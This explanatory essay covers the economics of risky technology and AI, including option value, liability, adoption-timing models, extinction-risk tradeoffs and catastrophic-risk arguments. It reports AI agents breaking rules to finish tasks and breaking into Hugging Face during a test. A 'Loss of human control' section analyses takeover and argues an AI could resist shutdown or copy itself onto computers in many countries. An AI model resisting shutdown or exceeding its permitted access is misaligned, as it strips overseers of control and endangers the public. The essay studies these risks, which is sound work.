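Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic argument for delay in 1974. They considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and nobody yet knows how much people will value the area later. They showed that a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify going ahead if better information is on its way. Waiting keeps the choice open, and economists call the benefit of doing so "option value".

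Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year, with a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 30 a year. Its expected net benefit is 1 a year (10 − 0.3 × 30). Society plans over two years and learns after the first whether the technology is harmful.

| Expected benefit over two years | If society can withdraw the technology | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 8 | 2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 7 | 7 |

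If society waits, it gives up a benefit of 1 in the first year. In the second year, it adopts the technology only if it is safe, which gives a 70 per cent chance of a benefit of 10. If society can withdraw the technology, it can adopt at once and still avoid the damage in the second year. The danger is the same whether or not the technology can be withdrawn, so the case for waiting depends on society being unable to withdraw it.

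The argument also requires someone to use the delay to learn more. Without new information, society faces the same gamble in the second year and has lost 1 by waiting. A pause on leaded petrol in 1926 would have achieved little unless the Public Health Service had done the research that its own committee recommended.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

Delay would matter less if firms expected to pay for all the damage they caused, because they would then have their own reasons to be careful. In the 1980s the legal economist Steven Shavell showed why liability fails when the damage is more than a firm can pay.

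Suppose a firm with assets of $100 million runs a 2 per cent risk of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. A safety measure costing $3 million would halve the risk. It would prevent $10 million of expected damage, so it is well worth taking for society as a whole. But the firm cannot lose more than $100 million, so the measure would cut its expected payments by only $1 million, and the firm does better without it.

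A firm has little reason to buy insurance for losses that would fall on others, so insurance alone does not solve this problem. A law could require firms to carry enough insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their precautions. A safety standard or a requirement for approval before sale also works, no matter how little the firm owns.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to liability. It compares ways of regulating two competing technologies whose harms are uncertain, and finds that liability often does better than advance restrictions because firms take possible harm into account without giving up a technology that may prove safe. But the harm in the model is at most twice the value of one step in a technology's quality, so the model does not cover cases like a billion-dollar accident at a $100 million firm. It therefore seems better to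 use liability when firms can afford to pay for the harm and advance restrictions when they cannot.

### How quickly a risky technology should spread

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the argument about delay to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In its model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage they do grows as the technology improves. Language models in secondary schools might be an example, because schools may be unable to remove them even if they turn out to harm learning.

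Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If sectors differ only in how much damage they could do, each should switch when its potential damage is below a threshold, L:

(L − α)/(ρ − gₙ) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gₒ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
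|---|---|---|
| α | Productivity of the new technology in a sector | 1 |
| e^(−q) | Quality of the old technology as a share of the new one's | Starts at 1 |
| μ | Probability that a disaster is coming | Starts at 20% |
| λ | Yearly rate at which a coming disaster arrives | 5% |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| ρ | Discount rate, at which future benefits lose value | 4% |
| gₒ | Yearly growth with the old technology | 2% |
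| gₙ | Yearly growth with the new technology | 2.6% or 3.8% |

The threshold and the damages are multiples of a sector's output with the new technology. The damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5 times that output.

With growth of 2.6 per cent, the probability of a disaster falls to 5.3 per cent after 30 years without one, and the old technology is then 83.5 per cent as good as the new one. The right-hand side of the formula is 0.165/(0.053 × 0.05 × 0.5) − 0.835/0.02, or about 83. Multiplying by 0.014, the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate, and adding 1 gives a threshold of 2.16. About 29 per cent of sectors have potential damages between 1 and 2.16, so those sectors should have switched.

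| Quiet years so far | Probability of disaster | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

With the slower technology, no sector should switch before about year 18, partly because little is lost by waiting. The new technology starts out no better than the old one and is only about 11 per cent better by year 18. A technology with large immediate benefits would justify a shorter wait.

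### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

The faster technology should start spreading earlier than the slower one, around year 9, but reach every sector later, in about year 59 instead of year 43. A sector that gets stuck does damage forever, and the damage grows at the same rate as the technology. The whole stream of damage is worth 71 times the first year's damage at 2.6 per cent growth (1/0.014) and 500 times at 3.8 per cent (1/0.002). Faster growth also increases the benefits, but most of them come far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share.

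Acemoglu and Lensman specify in the published version of their paper (2024) that rapid progress can be a reason for caution only if damages are large. The example also depends on a discount rate just above the growth rate. If the discount rate is 5 per cent instead of 4, 58 per cent of sectors switch by year 30 under the formula with the slower technology and 89 per cent with the faster one, so faster growth justifies faster adoption.

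### Why firms move too early

Firms leave out damage that falls on outsiders. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm counts only the square root of the damage it could do, so damage of 4 counts as 2. At 2.6 per cent growth, that firm would switch to the new technology around year 29, although it should wait until about year 40. By year 30, 92 per cent of sectors would have switched, when only 29 per cent should have.

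Firms may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order. Spreading disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so these platforms might be among the first to adopt the technology.

A Pigouvian tax could correct both problems if its rate varied by sector. For the firm in the example, the tax would be about 19 per cent of output in year 30. Governments rarely know enough to set such taxes, and a uniform tax can delay adoption but not change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date while leaving the others free to adopt it. Governments could combine this with a uniform tax.

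The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, because the technology's future benefits would otherwise be infinite. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. This assumption largely determines whether waiting is worthwhile.

### When people learn only by using a technology

Gans (2024) replaced that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology in the first period, so no harm can be discovered if nobody adopts it.

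In the earlier example, waiting was worth 7, but it is worth only 1 if society can learn about the technology only by using it. If society can also withdraw the technology, it should adopt it at once. That remains true even if the possible damage is 40 a year. Adoption then brings an expected loss of 2 in the first year but a 70 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the second, so it is worth 5 overall.

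If society cannot withdraw the technology, the best choice is a partial release. With damage of 30, adopting in about 58 per cent of the economy is worth 3, compared with 2 for adopting everywhere and 1 for waiting. A government that expects a small loss may also do best to start with a partial release. With damage of 35, adopting in about 47 per cent of the economy is worth roughly 1.1, compared with 0 for never adopting.

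The better assumption depends on the harm. Drug trials and experiments with mirror molecules can reveal a good deal before wide use. Gans points out that laboratory tests are less informative when the harm depends on how many people change their behaviour, as with a social media algorithm. AI can cause both kinds of harm. Developers can discover some dangers before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but no test can show how millions of people will come to depend on a product.

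Gans is too optimistic about learning from use, because he assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of his model's first period. Decades of widespread use revealed little about the harm from leaded petrol, because nobody independent was looking for it. Researchers may learn more from a small release with a proper comparison group than from a large release without one.

Withdrawing a technology also requires having a replacement. In his other paper, Gans gives the example of nuclear reactors. Heavy-water designs were initially cheaper to run and probably safer, but American submarines used light-water reactors, and companies building power stations adopted them too. By the time people worried about safety, the other designs had fallen behind. Funding research on less popular designs is one way to keep alternatives available, although Gans found that improving the leading technology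 is sometimes a better use of the money.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output, which does not suit a disaster that kills everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, weighs faster growth against the risk of such a disaster. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. Society can stop using AI at any point and keep what it has gained. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up".

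When to slow deployment depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists call the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. At a curvature of 2, well-being has a ceiling, and doubling today's consumption closes half the gap between current well-being and that ceiling.

In a model where AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. For the average American, it is now worth about six times. How long the rise from six to ten takes depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, consumption must grow 55-fold (e⁴), which takes 40 years and brings a total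 extinction risk of 33 per cent (1 − e^(−0.4)). At a curvature of 2, the value of life rises much faster with consumption, so society should stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent. At a curvature of 3, the total risk is about 2 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at any of these curvatures, because the threshold would fall to five times a year's consumption, which the value of life already exceeds.

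Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting for different benefits.

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk of extinction. Longer lives justify far more risk, because people value extra years even when they already have plenty to consume. Putting more weight on the future does not always make society more cautious. For example, if AI doubled the lifespans of everyone alive and all future generations, a planner who valued all those years equally would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

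That conclusion depends on treating a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would disagree, and Jones accepts that their view could justify more caution. The calculation also compares using AI now with never using it. If research could lower the risk, society might do better to wait, as Arrow and Fisher's argument implies. A 4 per cent risk could be acceptable if the alternative is giving up AI forever, but much too high if it is a ten-year delay.

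People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Jones (2025) suggests in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that entrepreneurs may be less averse to risk than most people. If so, the head of an AI company could sincerely favor a gamble that most of the public would refuse. The public would bear the risk anyway, which makes it an externality.

### How much to spend on safety

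Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that companies will develop advanced AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This counts only people already alive, and adding one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

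Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, again ignoring future generations. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was usually zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main example, the best amount would be zero.

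Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety research removes, so 15.8 per cent is not a useful target. In his slides, Jones makes the more modest claim that $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, would be easy to justify. He told his university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That seems likely, if only because a moderate increase would help show how much the spending reduces risk before anyone commits a large share of GDP.

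### How a weak rule can make products less safe

A government that decides to regulate must also choose which companies to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) models a company that develops general-purpose AI and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both companies can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with the product's final level of safety.

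Suppose revenue equals the final safety score, the companies split it equally, and adding x points of safety costs x²/100.

| Rule | Points added by developer | Points added by adapter | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Adapter must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Developer must reach 50 and adapter 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

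Setting a minimum score of 40 for the adapter makes the product less safe, even though it already scores 50. Because the adapter must now reach 40 alone if necessary, the developer stops paying for safety, and the final score falls to 40. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general shape, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety however the two companies share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. A minimum at or above the unregulated level of 50 cannot lower safety.

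When one company develops an AI product and another adapts it, rules for both can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its own extra effort but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. A promise to do more would not be credible, because the adapter could break it after the developer had paid for its share. A binding rule solves this commitment problem, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

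The backfiring effect occurs only if the developer would have paid for safety voluntarily. That is plausible when customers notice and pay for a safer product, but less so when safety mainly protects people who don't buy it. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes.

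## Could AI cause a sudden civilisational catastrophe?

Jones calculated how much risk of extinction is worth accepting, but he had to assume how large the risk is. No technology has destroyed a modern civilisation, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. People who fear a sudden catastrophe base their arguments mostly on nuclear weapons and thought experiments, and more recently on tests of AI.

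### Von Neumann's warning

Von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, gave an early version of this worry in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He thought the world had become "undersized and underorganized" for its technology. Until the early twentieth century, industrial societies could absorb disruption by expanding into new territory and joining into larger political units. People mostly used faster machines to operate over a larger area, because human habits and reaction times still set the pace of most activities. That expansion had to stop once it covered the whole planet.

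He saw the change first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia had enough room to retreat. Nuclear weapons then left no country enough time to devise a defence against a new kind of attack.

Von Neumann offered no general solution. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes him as writing, "For progress there is no cure." He thought the best anyone could do was make a long series of small, correct decisions. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints his warning that most first guesses about a technology's social effects are wrong. His advice resembles Collingridge's, and both work only if no single mistake is too large to recover from.

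### What nuclear weapons can teach

Nuclear weapons are the only technology that has threatened civilisation for decades. They also create an externality, because a large nuclear war would spread fallout to countries that had no part in it, and would probably cause crop failures there.

Deterrence works by making a first strike pointless. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that would probably survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines. Before then, according to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The first treaties limiting the two arsenals date from 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, and the United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 each, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Treaties explain only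 part of that fall, because much of it was due to the end of the Cold War. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than many people once feared.

Luck also helped prevent nuclear war. In November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Historians still disagree about how close such incidents came to causing a war.

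The absence of a nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, is weak evidence of safety. Rival powers have both had nuclear weapons for those 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, they would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one (0.99⁷⁷). If it had been 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 93 per cent, only about twice as high. But over the next century, the higher risk would mean a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war and the lower one about 10 per cent. The record also looks more reassuring than it is because people can look back only on a history they survived.

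New START, the last of the US-Russian nuclear arms treaties, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Trump wants any new treaty to include China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China refuses, and Russia wants limits on Britain and France as well.

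The Kremlin said in February that both sides saw a need for early talks, but six months later a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Even if the report is accurate, such a statement sets no limits on nuclear weapons. This system of control did not last, even though governments had built it over half a century for a danger that everyone recognised.

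### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from the world, and a few people in every country would have used it. It was luck that a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

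Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

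| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology that seemed worth using has a hidden, disastrous flaw | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
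| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |

Bostrom's Type 2b is the ordinary externality on a civilisational scale. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that half the world would do so to save less than 1 per cent of their income.

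Such technologies would be fatal in the present world because states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out secret plans, there is no dependable way to settle the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

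### His remedies and the case against them

Bostrom recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, because stopping technological development altogether would be hopeless and ruinously expensive. He sees less promise in changing people's motives. Suppose 10,000 people would use a terrible weapon, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would only lower the chance of devastation from 100 to 92.5 per cent.

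The remaining options are much stronger policing and global government. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so he suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off.

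Bostrom himself lists serious drawbacks and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them. A dictator could use the cameras to crush any opposition, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. These drawbacks seem close to decisive when the danger is still hypothetical. A lasting loss of the ability to correct mistakes is itself a form of civilisational destabilisation, so the system could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Oppression might also create more people who want to destroy society. Leaving the system switched off offers little protection, since the next government could switch it on.

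A surveillance system could also accuse far more innocent people than attackers. If it caught all 8,000 potential attackers but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would accuse 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, but even that ratio would require wrongly flagging only one innocent person in 10,000. Surveillance of citizens also does little to prevent wars between states, and he concedes that it could make them worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on governments with great control over their people.

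Narrower measures would sacrifice much less. Bostrom mentions that some laboratories could require background checks, and that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Such measures work only against dangers already identified.

The urn metaphor is also misleading in some ways. Inventors often have a good idea of what they are about to draw, as the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria did. Bostrom accepts this and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. A technology's colour can also change, since a vaccine or a software fix may remove a danger that an earlier invention created. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because no number of harmless inventions could show that the urn holds no black ball.

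The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs or computers. He also worries that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy, as it does in law. His demand for data is fair. It is a strong argument against universal surveillance but a weaker one against modest precautions, because the trend might become visible only with the first successful attack.

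### Why rare disasters get little attention

People often fail to protect shared resources such as fisheries, but they can learn from the damage and agree on limits. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) contrasts this with rare catastrophes and gives three reasons why societies neglect them. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they cannot recall something that has never happened. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The law also deters too little, because a disaster could bankrupt those responsible or destroy the courts that would have punished them.

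Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early against such risks is that nobody can learn from experience, not merely that the science is uncertain. Scientists were uncertain about CFCs too, but the ozone hole appeared while there was still time to tighten the rules.

A frightening scenario does not by itself justify government action. In a 2005 review of two books on catastrophe, Wiener points out that people can imagine an almost unlimited number of very unlikely disasters. Preventing one may also cause another. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that hit the Earth. He also notes research finding that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks instead of ignoring them. The public may take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, given how many Americans think AI is developing too fast.

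### From a dangerous ability to a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to disaster into four steps that each need their own evidence. An AI hazard must have serious effects in the real world, those effects must spread widely, and people must fail to stop them. For the damage to be permanent, recovery must also fail. If the steps were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, all four would happen only about 6 per cent of the time. But the steps may share a cause, which would make the whole sequence more likely. A long power cut, for example, could both spread the damage and hinder the response.

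### Misuse for biological weapons

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with some of their safety filters switched off. The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that laboratories handle routinely. Participants received only objectives and had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

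The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without it, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

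Because only nine people finished, the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it does not show that the models were useless.

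Newer models may help more. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's assessment doesn't conflict with the trial's finding, because Anthropic was describing skilled groups with money and the trial tested beginners. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published.

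Even a group that could make a dangerous virus would be far from destroying civilisation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people. The 1918 influenza killed 20 to 40 million people (roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the world's population), and governments survived. A pandemic would have to be several times deadlier to meet Bostrom's threshold. Biologists cannot rule out an engineered virus that deadly, but nobody has shown that AI makes one feasible.

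### Failure of critical infrastructure

Attackers have damaged essential services before. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. A mistake can cause much wider disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. The company withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but technicians had to repair many machines individually.

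AI could make a sudden civilisational catastrophe more likely in two ways. Agents can already break into the computers of real companies, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. And if banks, hospitals and power companies all come to rely on the same few models, one fault could affect all of them at once.

None of this is evidence of a collapse across many countries. Power grids use different equipment and run partly independently, and most cyberattacks leave the machinery intact. To cause a lasting disaster, attackers would probably have to destroy slow-to-replace equipment in many places at once. Large transformers, for example, can take a year or more to replace. The danger would grow if companies dismissed the staff who know how to run their systems by hand.

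### Loss of human control

An AI system could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. More computing power and a longer running time may help a system achieve almost any goal, so it could have a reason to resist being switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this depends on how the system is built and what limits it operates under. For people to lose control, the system would also have to be capable and persistent, have access to important resources, and face weak safeguards.

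In the incidents of 2026, agents broke rules to finish their tasks, which is evidence for part of the takeover scenario. But nobody has reported a system that kept running for long against its developers' wishes or acquired much power outside a computer network. The evidence for a takeover on a civilisational scale is still almost entirely theoretical. If a system did copy itself onto computers in many countries, though, an off switch at one company would no longer stop it.

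Some people in the field think the risk is very high. The Associated Press reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. These are personal judgements, and an outcome could be very bad without being sudden. If Amodei meant something close to extinction, his figure would be far above the 2 to 5 per cent risk that is acceptable in Jones's model for faster growth alone when well-being has a ceiling.

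Loss of control over AI would be an extreme externality, because everyone bears the risk while the developer collects most of the profit. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $100 billion by skipping six months of safety tests, and that this added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. The judge Richard Posner, in a book that Wiener reviewed, put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. At that figure, the expected cost of the extra risk to the world is $600 billion. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and its expected net gain from skipping the tests is $99 billion.

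Unlike the sellers of leaded petrol, the company's executives would die in the disaster too, so they have some reason to be careful, but competition weakens it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what the scientists would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might well have tested the bomb anyway, fearing that Hitler would get one first. An AI company that expects a less careful rival to overtake it can reason the same way.

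### Bottlenecks, defences and recovery

The simplest reply to these fears is that an AI system that designed a weapon would still need materials, equipment and people to build it, and somebody could notice at each step. The difficulties that novices had in the laboratory support this reply. It will weaken if AI gets better at guiding people through practical work or controls more robots, so these obstacles need regular testing.

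AI can also help defenders by finding software flaws before attackers do, and it may speed up outbreak detection and vaccine design. Whether this is enough depends partly on timing, because a defender who finds a flaw must repair every vulnerable computer, while an attacker may need only one that hasn't been repaired. Giving defenders early access to powerful models is therefore a sensible way to apply Bostrom's advice to put protective technology first.

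The strongest argument against permanent collapse is that societies have recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, more than twice Bostrom's threshold as a share of the population, yet most governments and towns carried on. Modern cities might cope less well because they depend on much longer supply chains. Governments can improve the odds by storing food, spare parts and offline copies of essential data, which would also help after a war or a solar storm. These preparations would help least against an AI system beyond human control, which might keep interfering with rebuilding after a plague would have died down.

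## Could AI weaken civilisation gradually, faster than institutions adapt?

Philosophers and AI researchers have made three arguments that AI could, over years or decades, erode societies' ability to keep order and correct mistakes, even without a takeover or an engineered plague. This decline would be an externality, because a company that replaces its staff or floods the internet with fake videos pays almost nothing for its small share of the harm. The main counterargument is that AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt.

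### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" AI catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one. Her argument that an accumulative catastrophe is possible has three premises:

1. AI causes many moderate harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses.
2. These harms spread between connected systems and make each other worse, so society becomes less able to absorb shocks.
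3. Sooner or later, a shock arrives that a healthy society would have survived.

She concludes that AI could cause an irreversible collapse even if no single AI system could do so alone. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and criminals can easily hack household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, while widespread distrust makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

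Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100, and five harms each reduce that capacity by a tenth. Together they reduce it to 59 (100 × 0.9⁵), so a shock of 60, which the society could once have survived, now causes a collapse. But if people repair each harm before the next one arrives, the capacity never falls below 90. The argument depends on whether harms arrive faster than people can repair them, which nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test her hypothesis with simulations.

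She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is mixed evidence for her argument, because governments and food supplies mostly held up, and the same connections carried vaccines around the world.

### When states and firms stop needing people

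Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes, spending and consent.
2. AI will be able to do most of what people do for them, often better or more cheaply.
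3. Competition will push states and firms to use it, and those that hold back will fall behind.
4. Votes and laws will not fully make up for the lost dependence, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture.

People could then lose their influence permanently. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but have less and less say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

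The first premise is easy to overlook because people have always been needed. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Similarly, Dafoe suggests in *AI Governance* that the gains of workers and liberal institutions over the past two centuries depended on new technology making both more useful, economically and militarily, and that this may not continue.

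### From wages to political leverage

The link between automation and political power is easiest to see in taxes. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and AI then doubles the country's output but halves total wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 170 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 34 |
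| Total revenue | 26 | 43 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 21% |

The government is much richer, but workers' take-home pay has fallen from 42 to 21. If the government raised the tax on profits to 23 per cent, its revenue would be about 22 higher than before automation, enough to replace the 21 that workers lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how automation could leave people unable to afford basic necessities. In this example, that would happen only if the government chose not to share the money.

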